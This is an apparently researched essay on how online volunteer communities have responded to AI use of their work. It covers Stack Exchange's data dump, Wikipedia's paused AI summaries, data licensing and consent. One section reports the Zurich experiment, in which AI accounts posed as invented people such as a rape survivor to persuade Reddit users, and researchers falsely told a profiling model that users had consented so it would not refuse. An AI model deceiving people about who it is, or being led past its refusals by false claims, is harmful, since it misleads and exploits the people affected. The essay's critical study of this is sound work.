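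On 28 March 2023 the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told a database engineer to switch off the upload. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later published part of their conversation. Chandrasekar asked who was downloading the files, and the engineer replied that they didn't really know, because the Internet Archive didn't require a login. The engineer also warned that users would notice and suggested explaining the change to them first, but the company didn't. It laid the engineer off in May, and on 7 June, two days after the strike letter appeared, a user asked where the June dump was.

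Stack Overflow's chief technology officer said the company had stopped publishing its data dump to prevent AI developers from misusing the data. Striking volunteers added the dump's return to their demands. About a week later the company agreed to resume it and said it had "no intention of restricting/charging community members". Jeff Atwood, the site's co-founder, welcomed the decision and called the licence "part of our contract with the community".

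The pause probably had little effect on AI companies. As jlericson pointed out, ChatGPT's knowledge at the time ended in September 2021, so OpenAI could already have used years of older dumps, and developers could still collect newer answers from the public pages.

In July 2024 Stack Exchange moved its data dump to its own website. Users now had to log in and declare that they wanted the file for projects that "do not include training a large language model", according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. At first they also had to download each site's file separately. By then the company had made deals with Google and OpenAI, and the protest text *Save the data dump* accused it of protecting its revenue in the name of protecting the community.

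Stack Overflow saw the change to its data-dump process as a balance between licensing the content and keeping it open for community use. In *Ongoing community data protection* (2024), the company warned that AI summaries in search engines could end up "choking off traffic and attribution". Contributors disagreed about how bad the change was. In *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, one called it "a wall standing in a place that had no wall before". Another, who had seen worse drafts, described it instead as "potholes and speedbumps".

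AMtwo and others argued that the declaration broke the licence, which forbids additional restrictions. They may be right, since the declaration discourages a use that BY-SA allows. But the only stated penalty for passing the data on for training is losing future downloads. BY-SA governs what people do with a copy they already have and doesn't require a host to provide copies.

The complaint about broken promises is stronger. The company had promised to ask contributors how they used the dump, but it surveyed them only about its API, a separate service that lets programs request individual posts. It also stopped the old uploads before the new system was ready.

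Volunteers now repost the company's files to the Internet Archive. They say in the notes to *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (Stack Exchange Community, 2025) that the company began inserting watermarks or false data in June 2025, though the December files appeared clean. False entries can mislead researchers studying the answers as easily as they can spoil AI training data.

### What different objectors want

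An interviewee who had been both a moderator and a community manager told Wu and colleagues that many people accepted the company's wish to earn money from commercial users, but objected to it closing off data it had promised to share with researchers and future users. To satisfy them, the company would have to regularly publish a complete copy of the data under the original licence. It could still sell faster access, but AI developers would get the free copy too.

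Other contributors mainly want credit. The blogger ldodds (2024) wrote in *Acceptable answers only* that attribution was all they had ever expected for a useful answer, and that the OpenAI deal might be an improvement if ChatGPT cited its sources. Stack Overflow says in *Defining socially responsible AI* that products built on its public data must credit the most relevant posts. If AI companies actually do this, it will address much of the complaint, whereas paying Stack Exchange doesn't credit the people who wrote the answers.

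Neither remedy helps a person who doesn't want AI companies to use their work at all. A fan writer might be even less happy if a chatbot credited her for its erotica. To keep her stories out of training, she needs either a law that developers obey or a barrier that they can't easily get round. The barrier will also annoy contributors who object to enclosure, as the 2024 login did. A survey that asked only whether people were unhappy about AI companies using their answers could count all of these contributors on the same side.

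## The view that hosts must serve readers and keep the site alive

Hosts have to think about readers as well as contributors, and about how to pay for the site. An editor who dislikes a new feature can object in a discussion, but someone who looks up an illness and can't follow the article will probably leave. Hosts argue that their duty to serve readers and keep the site alive sometimes justifies using AI against contributors' wishes.

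### Readers, visits and money

In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimated that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month and about 273,000 edit it, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. The reader figure counts devices, so a person who uses a phone and a laptop appears twice. The editor figure depends on who counts as an editor. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* gives more than 600,000 accounts that had made an edit in the previous 30 days, which is still only one for every 2,500 readers.

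The Foundation is worried about the fall in visits to Wikipedia. Nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google, and the Foundation believes this traffic is in "structural decline" as people read AI summaries and ask chatbots instead. In October 2025 it reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year. That figure was still current in June 2026, when Jimmy Wales called the fall significant but not catastrophic, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026).

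Researchers at the University of Washington tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. They found that the summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5% (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). If nine in ten visits come from search, that is a loss of about 4.5% of all visits, or a little over half of the 8%. This comparison is rough, because the two figures may cover different periods and Google disputes the measure. The Foundation doesn't expect to reverse the trend soon. One of its targets is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

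Pew counted more than 88 billion views by crawlers, AI bots and other software in 2025, compared with an average of about 185 billion human views a year over the past decade. Serving a page to a program can also cost more than serving one to a person. Most people want the same popular articles, and the Foundation keeps copies of these on servers around the world, but a program that copies everything also requests obscure pages that the main servers have to fetch. Wales said in an interview carried by LexisNexis that Wikipedia's 8 million donors were not giving "in order to subsidize these huge AI companies".

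Wikipedia has no advertisements, so it doesn't lose money directly when someone reads a summary on Google instead. The Foundation fears losing donors and editors over time, because they start out as readers. If readers became editors at the same rate as before, an 8% fall in readers would eventually mean about 22,000 fewer editors. The actual loss is probably smaller, because someone who is satisfied with a two-line summary on a search page was never very likely to start editing.

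Stack Overflow has lost far more. Programmers asked about 200,000 questions a month there in 2014, and by late 2025 the number had fallen by at least three-quarters. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it, but programmers now take many of their questions to a chatbot. The site relied mainly on advertising, which needs visitors, and the company has since turned from that to selling its data to AI developers.

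### How the summaries began

The simple summaries that Wikipedia's editors rejected in 2025 came out of the Wikimedia Foundation's research on readers. According to the project's page, *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments/Simple Article Summaries*, most articles are long and use language well above the reading level of an average adult. Readers needed a quick overview in words they could understand. Volunteers already write easier versions by hand, for example in Simple English Wikipedia and the Basque Txikipedia, but these projects exist in only a few languages, and editors have to rewrite what they have already written.

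In August 2024 the Foundation discussed machine-written adaptations of articles with editors at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference. By the Foundation's account, these editors thought the ideas could make Wikipedia easier to learn from, and they wanted some control over what the machine produced, clear labels on it, and not too much work in advance. The Foundation thus consulted some editors before it built anything. But people who travel to a conference and choose a session on AI are an unusual group, and most of the editors who objected ten months later would have had no reason to follow the discussion.

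In October eight people tried a prototype that summarised the introduction to the article on dopamine, and found the summary useful and easy to use. The Wikimedia Foundation describes their trust in it differently on two pages. The project page reports "a high level of trust", while the page on the wider programme, *Reading/Web/Content Discovery Experiments*, calls their trust "appropriate". Trust is appropriate only if the summary is reliable, and people who needed an easier explanation of dopamine were poorly equipped to judge that.

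A larger trial ran from 4 to 17 December 2024 among people who had installed a browser extension for the Foundation's experiments. Closed summaries appeared on 10,198 page views, and readers opened 825 of them, about 8%. The Foundation also asked whether the summary was useful and received 101 answers, three-quarters of them "yes". These answers may not represent readers in general, because the participants had chosen to install experimental software and most of those who opened a summary didn't answer. Readers can also find a summary useful without noticing that it is wrong. *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that editors later checked the summaries and found inaccuracies and promotional phrasing.

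### A test that never started

On 2 June 2025 the Foundation announced its two-week, opt-in test for about a tenth of visitors to Wikipedia's mobile site, on a limited set of articles. The summaries came from the December trial and were written by Aya, an open-weight model from the company Cohere that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Each summary would carry the label "unverified". Once editors had a way to check summaries, the ones they approved would be labelled "verified" instead.

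The Foundation called the summaries "machine-generated, but editor moderated", according to Gizmodo. But it had not yet designed the moderation, and the test would show readers text that no editor could correct. It planned to survey the English, French, Japanese and Spanish editions about how editors should add, remove and patrol summaries, and to work out a process from the answers.

The Foundation had also decided that the project would count as a success if readers opened the summaries more than 4% of the time and the summaries didn't shorten visits or reduce the number of pages people viewed. Oddly, the project was meant to help people understand articles, but it didn't set out to measure whether they understood them better. The targets didn't test accuracy either, so summaries that were pleasant to read but false could have met them all.

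Editors responded with comments such as "Yuck" and "Absolutely not", but many also gave reasons. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quoted one editor who told the Foundation that the test would do "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Others found mistakes in the sample summary of the dopamine article, which also repeatedly used the word "our", something Wikipedia's style manual discourages.

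Another editor argued that people introduce errors and bias into Wikipedia all the time, but others correct them, and the faults tend to even out over the years. The Foundation was proposing to give the most prominent place on the page to a single author, an AI model with known problems of accuracy and neutrality, and to let nobody else edit what it wrote. The same objection would apply if the Foundation had hired a gifted science writer and let only her edit the summaries, so it doesn't depend on the model being worse than a typical human editor.

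Some people also thought the summaries were unnecessary because a Wikipedia article already opens with one. This objection addresses only half of the Foundation's research, because the opening gives an overview but, on a technical subject, is often as hard to read as the rest of the article.

The complaint about consultation is harder to judge because both sides were partly right. Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* quotes an editor who found it "laughable" that the Foundation had described the idea as already discussed, because the only participant in the discussion it linked to was a Foundation employee. The Foundation replied that the announcement was part of its usual process of building a prototype and then asking volunteers what they think. Editors did get to object before the test began, and their objections stopped it. But by then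 the Foundation had spent nearly a year on the idea and had planned the test for that month, and the survey it described would have asked editors more about how to moderate summaries than about whether to have them.

The Foundation soon said it would pause the launch, and after 11 days of discussion the team put the project on hold. Some reports, including 404 Media's, implied that the test was already running, and Engadget corrected its story on 13 June. The project page describes the mobile test only as in preparation. Only people who had installed the extension in December had seen the summaries while reading Wikipedia.

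### The Foundation's AI strategy

A few weeks before the announcement, the Foundation had published an AI strategy for 2025 to 2028. Nearly everything in it was for volunteers. In the passage that The Living Library reproduces, the Foundation promised to invest in four things:

- automating tedious tasks for the people who patrol Wikipedia for bad edits
- making information easier to find, so that editors have more time for judgement and discussion
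- automating the translation and adaptation of common topics, to help editors add local perspectives
- guiding new volunteers as they learn to edit

The Foundation had considered investing in AI-generated knowledge and decided against it. It was concerned about bias and invented facts, and thought that putting AI first could discourage its existing volunteers, according to Data Phoenix. It committed to open models, transparency and what TechSpot describes as "human agency over full automation".

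The summaries followed some of these principles. Aya was an open model, and the summaries were labelled as unverified. But a tool that writes explanations for readers fits none of the four headings. Only the third involves generating much text, and there an editor would presumably decide what to do with the translation before anyone read it. The Foundation announced the summaries after correctly predicting that machine-written content would discourage volunteers.

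After the pause, a spokesperson said the Foundation had no plans for "bringing a summary feature to the wikis without editor involvement". The Foundation thus promised editors consultation but not a binding say. That June, editors opened a request for comment to agree on a common position on how the Foundation develops AI.

In January 2026 the Foundation was still demonstrating AI experiments for readers, such as semantic search, according to Bjork-James. Semantic search looks for passages with a similar meaning to the question, even if they use different words. It may return a poor passage, but editors wrote the sentences and can change them, so it avoids the main objection to the summaries.

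The technical plan for 2026–27 also stays closer to what editors have written. Datta, a volunteer's guide to the plan in effect, lists features that present Wikipedia's "existing content" in more helpful and memorable ways, along with easier editing on phones and faster detection of vandalism. It doesn't list machine-written summaries. The Foundation published a draft of the overall plan and asked for comments until 31 May, so editors could object to a project before anyone had built a prototype, though they still couldn't veto it.

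### Features on Stack Exchange and Reddit

Stack Exchange gave its volunteers more control when it tested Answer Assistant, a tool that generated answers. The experiment ran only on sites whose moderators had first agreed to it. The software hid each answer until people had checked it, so readers would see a false answer only if the checkers missed the error.

This arrangement addresses most of the Wikipedia editors' complaints, but it takes more of the volunteers' time. Someone has to read every generated answer, including the bad ones that nobody else will see. The moderators who agree to the experiment may not do most of the checking. On a site with three moderators and fifty regular answerers, it would be reasonable to ask the answerers for their agreement too.

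Reddit gave moderators much less say over Reddit Answers, which it launched in December 2024. The tool uses posts and comments from across the site to write answers to people's questions. Reddit also began showing suggested answers next to ordinary discussions. In October 2025, its app showed one about treating pain without opioids beside a discussion in a subreddit for family doctors. The answer suggested kratom, a plant-based drug that acts on the same brain receptors as opioids.

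The moderators of a medical subreddit could have deleted a comment that gave this advice, but they could not switch off the feature that produced it, even inside their own subreddit. After moderators complained, Reddit stopped showing such suggestions on sensitive topics. That probably removed the worst cases, but the company decided which topics were sensitive, and it acted only after somebody had noticed a dangerous answer.

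Reddit can fairly say that the tool helps people find advice in old threads, and that no single moderator speaks for a site with so many forums. Those are good reasons not to let one moderator shut it down everywhere, but weak reasons to deny moderators a switch for their own subreddits, where Reddit already lets them write strict rules about what members may post. People could still use the tool on the rest of the site.

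### Who gets the money from AI companies

All three hosts also sell access to what contributors have written. Stack Overflow's customers include OpenAI, and some contributors deleted their answers in response to that deal. In the prospectus for its 2024 public share offering, Reddit put the total value of its data contracts at $203 million over two to three years. The money goes to the companies and, if they make a profit, to their owners. Contributors don't get any of it, although Reddit let some moderators and active users buy stock at the offering price.

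Stack Overflow needs the income from selling its data to chatbot developers because its traffic has fallen. But its answers make chatbots better at programming, which gives programmers less reason to post on the site. The deals may therefore help to reduce the supply of new answers that makes the data worth buying.

The Foundation sells access through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. These companies could copy Wikipedia for free, but the service lets their programs request articles directly instead of crawling millions of pages to find out what editors have changed. The Foundation plans to move more commercial bots onto the service. Wales said in June 2026 that the Foundation was also starting to block companies that behaved badly, though he didn't yet know how well that would work.

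Enterprise's income goes to a charity with no shareholders and helps pay for the servers that editors use. But *Mining the commons*, a critique from March 2026, argues that these deals do more than recover costs. It argues that volunteers supply the raw material and the legitimacy while AI platforms "capture the margins", and that contributors have no way to allow public-spirited uses while refusing corporate ones.

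The first complaint may well be true, because an AI company could earn far more from Wikipedia than it pays the Foundation. But if the Foundation cancelled the contracts, the companies could go back to copying the free pages, and donors would cover the cost. The second complaint is about the licence, which permits commercial use whether or not anyone pays. Contributors could not have stopped the contracts on any of the three sites, but on Wikipedia the contracts took very little from them that they had not already given away under the licence.

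A host that depends on payments from AI companies may also become reluctant to upset them. The Foundation faces less of this risk while most of its money comes from donations, which gives it another reason to worry about losing readers.

### What hosts can justify

Serving readers and keeping a site alive are different aims, though hosts tend to mention them together. The Foundation complains in its draft plan that many people "visit briefly, find a single fact, and leave", and it wants to make the site "stickier". But a reader who wanted to know when a bridge opened and left with the date has been served well. The Foundation needs that reader to come back, donate or edit, even if the reader has no reason to. So a feature that a host defends by pointing to readers may help them, or it may mainly keep them on the site.

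On difficult articles, the two aims do coincide. A father whose daughter has just been diagnosed with a kidney disease might open the Wikipedia article, give up at the third technical term and ask a chatbot to explain it. He would still end up reading machine-written text, but the editors' refusal would have sent him elsewhere for it, possibly without a label or a link to the article.

The editors reply that he can already get an unchecked explanation anywhere, and that Wikipedia's value is that people have checked it. An unverified summary would put Wikipedia's name on the same thing the chatbot gives him. This seems to me a sound objection to unverified summaries, but it also suggests that editors should be more open to verified ones.

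Volunteers could not realistically check a summary for every one of English Wikipedia's seven million articles, which would take more than a million hours at ten minutes each. But editors could pick 10,000 articles that are both widely read and hard to follow, and 200 volunteers could check those summaries in eight to nine hours each. They would have to check a summary again whenever its article changed substantially. Still, the job is small enough that editors could choose to take it on, and they could drop it if the summaries needed too much correction.

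Hosts also can't assume they speak for readers, who don't choose the Foundation's trustees or Reddit's directors any more than they choose Wikipedia's editors. The Foundation does have staff who study readers, and it has found that many articles are too hard. Editors who reject its remedy should respond to that finding. But the finding doesn't settle which remedy is best, and editors who have spent years explaining subjects like dopamine to general readers probably know something about that.

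Hosts that are losing traffic still have time to ask their volunteers. An 8% fall in a year is serious, but the Foundation could have spent two months asking editors about summaries before it scheduled a test. Stack Overflow is in a more urgent position, but it also has even more reason to be careful, because it can't sell new answers if the people who write them leave.

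## Whether anyone consented

People who want AI companies to ask first and people who want free work to stay free both appeal to what contributors agreed to. They mostly accept the same facts but disagree about what counts as consent.

### What makes consent valid

Consent makes it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed, but commits an assault by operating on one who hasn't. In 1947 American judges who had tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners wrote the Nuremberg Code, which begins with voluntary consent. In 1979 a US government commission added in the Belmont Report that people must receive enough information and understand it. Philosophers argue about the details, but most accept something like these five conditions:

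- Informed: the person understands what will happen and what the main risks are.
- Specific: the agreement covers this use. Someone who lends a friend a car for a trip to the airport hasn't agreed to a week's holiday.
- Voluntary: the person can refuse without facing a threat or a serious loss.
- Revocable: the person can change their mind about whatever hasn't happened yet.
- Given by someone entitled to give it: a tenant can't consent to the sale of the house.

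A programmer who posted on Stack Overflow in 2012 easily met two of these. Nobody forced her to post, and she was entitled to license her own answer. She could have known that companies might reuse it, because the licence allowed that. But she could not have known that a company would use it to build a program that answers other people's questions and draws visitors away from the site.

Defenders of free use can compare a contributor's open licence to the consent people give when they donate tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for medical research. Donors often agree to studies that nobody has designed yet, which ethicists call broad consent. The comparison shows that people can validly agree to uses they don't foresee. But a biobank usually has a committee that reviews new studies, and donors can withdraw samples that researchers haven't used. An open licence provides no such committee,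 and contributors can't revoke it. Deleting an answer also doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

The same licence could be enough consent for one contribution but not for another, depending on how personal the contribution is. An explanation of how to sort a list is much like a gift to strangers, and we don't expect to take gifts back. A pseudonymous post about a miscarriage is much more personal, and its author has a better claim to change her mind about sharing it.

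Terms of service are weaker evidence of consent than a licence someone chose. Few people read them, the company can change them, and anyone who refuses has to leave the site. In 2012 Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week to see whether this would change the mood of their own posts. The researchers later wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy, but the policy did not tell users that anyone would try to make them sadder.

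Researchers who only read public posts often assume they need no consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. It also describes a team that had ethical approval but retracted its paper after complaints that it had distressed the community it studied.

### The Zurich experiment

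In all these cases, someone later stretched a general agreement. The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview is a clearer test of consent, because no licence or terms of service gave strangers permission to deceive the subreddit's members.

People who post an opinion on r/changemyview award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The subreddit has about 3.8 million subscribers and forbids undisclosed AI content. Over about four months starting in November 2024, accounts run by researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments there, according to The Decoder.

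The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three treatments, to which the researchers randomly assigned discussions. In the "generic" treatment, the language models were given only the post. In the "personalised" treatment, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community" treatment, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

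The planned instructions barred the models from lying about facts but let them make up a persona, as Willison (2025) noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed moderators to release them. They found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity, 46% referred to the identity of the person they were answering or of some other group, and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have.

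The draft reported that 18% of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic ones and 9% of those from the community-trained model. About 3% of human comments earned one. On these figures, the personalised replies did better than 98% of the subreddit's expert persuaders, people who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

These results probably overstate how persuasive the accounts were. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving a sample of 478. Together, the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though some of those comments may have been follow-ups in the same discussion. That is still more than twice the human rate, but a delta records only a public concession, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted. The experiment also can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented life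 stories.

The researchers guessed people's personal traits without asking their permission, and could not show that this made the arguments more persuasive. The personalised rate was only one percentage point higher than the generic rate, and with so few observations that difference could easily be chance.

### How the moderators found out

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee could only make recommendations, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants or obeying the subreddit's rule. They described the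 study as approved. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

Logan MacGregor, a new moderator, opened the subreddit's mail early on 17 March 2025 and found a message from the researchers disclosing the study. He told the podcast Community Signal that the moderators took several days to understand what had happened. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it, among other things, to apologise, oppose publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

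The university formally warned the lead researcher but said that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because it had yielded "important insights" at minimal risk. On 26 April the moderators told their members everything except the researchers' names, in a post called *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with communities before future experiments.

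### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the experiment could work only if people didn't know about it. Political operatives who use AI to sway a forum won't disclose it, so a study that labelled its comments would not have measured the danger. The team also chose a place where people ask others to challenge their views, and said that a human had reviewed every comment.

Research ethics sometimes permits studies without consent. American rules let a review board waive it if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. The Zurich team had to show something similar, and its most plausible claim is that secrecy was necessary.

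But other researchers have studied hidden AI persuasion with people who agreed to take part. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned only at the end whether a human or a model had tried to persuade them. The main experiment ran on 10 February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still active. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants learned afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and researchers corrected false claims before participants left. People can agree in advance to some deception without knowing exactly what it will be.

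Such studies have since answered much of the question. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations and found that the AI was reliably more persuasive. The AI also raised almost three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers.

Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The study assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The finding is compatible with the Zurich results, because people on r/changemyview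 had asked for an argument. It suggests that those results are weak evidence about covert persuasion of people who haven't asked for one.

The Zurich design did have one advantage over a study of volunteers, who know they are being watched and may argue differently than they would among strangers on Reddit. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested a compromise based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. The researchers could have asked members whether they would accept this type of deception, without saying when it would happen. The moderators say they would have refused. The researchers would then have had to go elsewhere or do without this evidence, but expecting a refusal doesn't excuse them from asking.

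The other parts of the defence are weaker. People who post on r/changemyview do agree to hear opposing arguments, but from people, under rules that forbid undisclosed AI. A man who posts about sexual violence against men will reasonably give extra weight to a reply from a fellow survivor, but here the survivor didn't exist. According to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers also pointed out that their comments had been "consistently well-received", with over 20,000 upvotes. But members upvoted those comments believing a person had written them, so their approval can't count as consent after the fact.

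The human review wasn't much of a safeguard either. The study plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed a researcher to check a comment "before or shortly after" it appeared. The reviewers also let the invented rape survivor through, so they evidently weren't checking whether the life stories were true.

According to 404 Media, the researchers also told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none of them had. The researchers probably included the line so that the model wouldn't refuse, but it shows that they knew consent would normally be required.

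MacGregor thought the researchers had meant well. They answered the moderators' questions quickly and handed over their ethics documents. He removed a death threat against them from the subreddit, and he mainly criticized a system in which no ethics board could reject a study. Most of his fellow moderators were less forgiving of the researchers.

Someone can condemn this experiment and still think it acceptable for AI companies to train on public posts, because a company that copies an answer doesn't lie to the person who wrote it or pretend to be her friend. The experiment shows that good intentions and public access don't replace consent when researchers deceive people, but it doesn't settle how much consent copying requires.

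### Can a community consent?

The moderators also objected on behalf of the whole subreddit, writing that "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Even if every person who received an AI reply had agreed to it, thousands of others would have read the same discussion. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people and, if not, whether the subreddit could serve its purpose. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the AI accounts misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated, most of whose members had never visited the subreddit.

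These are harms to a group, so it seems natural to ask the group for consent. A group can act despite individual objections, but a majority may then bind people who voted against the decision, or a few moderators may bind millions of people who never chose them. If each person decides separately instead, anyone can opt out, but a single objector may be able to block something that affects a shared space.

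Research ethicists have dealt with this most seriously in work with Indigenous peoples. In the early 1990s, Arizona State University researchers collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and were worried about diabetes. The donors signed a consent form that referred broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders", much as contributors accept a broad licence. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins, which concerns every member, including those who gave no blood. In 2010 the university returned the remaining samples and paid $700,000 to 41 members.

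Indigenous data governance is based on the principle that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures as part of their right to govern themselves. This goes further than protecting groups from careless research. In 1998 First Nations in Canada set out four principles: ownership, control, access and possession. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These were a response to an open-data movement that had concentrated on making data easy to reuse and paid little attention to who had power over it.

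A subreddit can't claim this kind of authority. Its members aren't a people, they have no history of outsiders taking their land and ancestors' remains, and they can leave in a few seconds. The bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2000 that a community can give or refuse consent only if it has a legitimate political authority to speak for its members. Researchers should consult communities that lack one, but can't treat what they hear as consent.

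By that standard, r/changemyview's moderators could not have consented for everyone. They decide by consensus among themselves, and they brought MacGregor onto the team because they needed help with reported comments. Members questioned several of their decisions, including waiting almost six weeks to tell anyone and keeping the researchers anonymous. Those decisions may have been good, but moderators acting on members' behalf could also have made a bad decision about the experiment.

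Even so, the researchers should have needed the moderators' permission. Moderators need much less authority to refuse a study than to accept one. Members lose very little by a refusal, since anyone willing can volunteer for research elsewhere, whereas accepting a study may expose some members to something they would have refused. Ethics policies for research with Indigenous peoples similarly treat community approval as an addition to individual consent. A First Nation can agree to a study without obliging any of its members to take part.

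For low-risk research without deception, the moderators' agreement may be enough. The Coalition recommends CivilServant's community-led experiments, which test moderation ideas with communities that want answers. In one, the researcher J. Nathan Matias and the moderators of r/science tested whether posting the rules at the top of a discussion made newcomers more likely to follow them. The moderators could have posted those rules anyway, and asking every reader to sign a consent form first would be excessive.

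English Wikipedia's editors can ban AI-written articles by consensus because they share the encyclopedia and it needs rules. But if 60% of the writers on Archive of Our Own voted to license every story to an AI company, the other 40% could reasonably object that the majority had no right to license their stories. Licensing Wikipedia articles is a harder case, since hundreds of people may have written one together. Letting each of them withdraw a sentence would ruin the article, so any permission beyond the existing licence would have to come from a collective decision that some of them would dislike.

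### What it costs to ask

Researchers can ask authors individually for consent on a small scale. *FicSim* (Johnson, Bertsch et al., 2025) is a collection of fan fiction built to test whether language models can tell how similar two long stories are in plot, theme, style and other respects. The archive already allowed academics to collect information about its stories, but the researchers asked each author for permission anyway.

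The researchers left a comment on each story they wanted, linking to an explanation of the project. They promised to test models on the stories but never train on them, to replace authors' pseudonyms with numbers, and to require anyone who downloaded the collection to accept the same ban on training. Authors who agreed signed a form, and they can have a story removed at any time without giving a reason. This process meets all five conditions about as well as a public dataset can. Removing a story doesn't delete it from copies that people have already downloaded, although the researchers number each version so that others can say which one they used.

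Johnson and colleagues ended up with 90 stories, ranging from about 10,000 to 489,000 words. The dataset that nyuuzyou took from the same archive without asking was about 140,000 times larger. They don't give a response rate, so we can't tell how many authors refused and how many never saw the message.

Ninety stories were enough for the researchers' purpose. They could compare the models' judgements with the writers' detailed labels, and the stories were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. The models relied heavily on superficial clues, such as who had written a story or which series it was based on, and were poor at comparing themes and plots. A developer training a large language model needs billions of words, so it would need a much easier way of asking writers for permission.

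The archive made contacting authors harder than necessary. It has no private messages, and a member of its support staff had told the researchers that they could reach authors through comments. Their ethics approval required them to send everyone the same introduction, which looked like spam, and the archive temporarily suspended their account. They appealed and lost. When the suspension ended, they stopped collecting because they didn't want to worsen relations between fan writers and AI researchers.

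An archive that wants researchers to ask authors for consent could, for example, add a setting where authors say whether researchers may contact them, and for what kinds of study. Researchers wouldn't contact authors who had never used the setting, and a team like Johnson's could write to those who had agreed without looking like spammers.

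## Whom the objectors speak for

A community's refusal of AI usually comes from some of its most active members. Most contributors never joined the discussion, and hardly any readers knew about it. Critics can therefore dismiss the refusal as the work of a vocal minority, but low participation alone doesn't show whether everyone else disagreed.

### How many people took part

Only 42 to 46 editors, depending on the report, voted on English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline, two of them against it. Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime volunteer, writes in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) that the edition has had about 40,000 contributors since 2010. By that count, roughly one contributor in 900 voted. Pew Research Center uses a looser count, which includes any account with an edit in the past 30 days. It gives about 270,000 accounts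 on the English edition, or roughly one voter for every 6,000 accounts.

The German vote drew 316 people. Wikimedia Deutschland, the charity that supports German-speaking editors, reports in *Knowledge is human* that about 37,000 volunteers a month worked on the German edition in 2025, 5,000 of them especially active. If all the voters came from those 5,000, turnout was about 6%, more than 50 times the English figure.

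| Refusal | People who took part | Comparison group | Share | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia guideline, March 2026 | 42 to 46 editors | About 40,000 contributors | 0.1% | 249 million page views a day |
| German Wikipedia ban, February 2026 | 316 voters | About 5,000 especially active volunteers | 6% | 30 million page views a day |
| Stack Exchange strike letter, June 2023 | Over 120 moderators | About 540 moderators | 22% | Over 100 million visitors a month |

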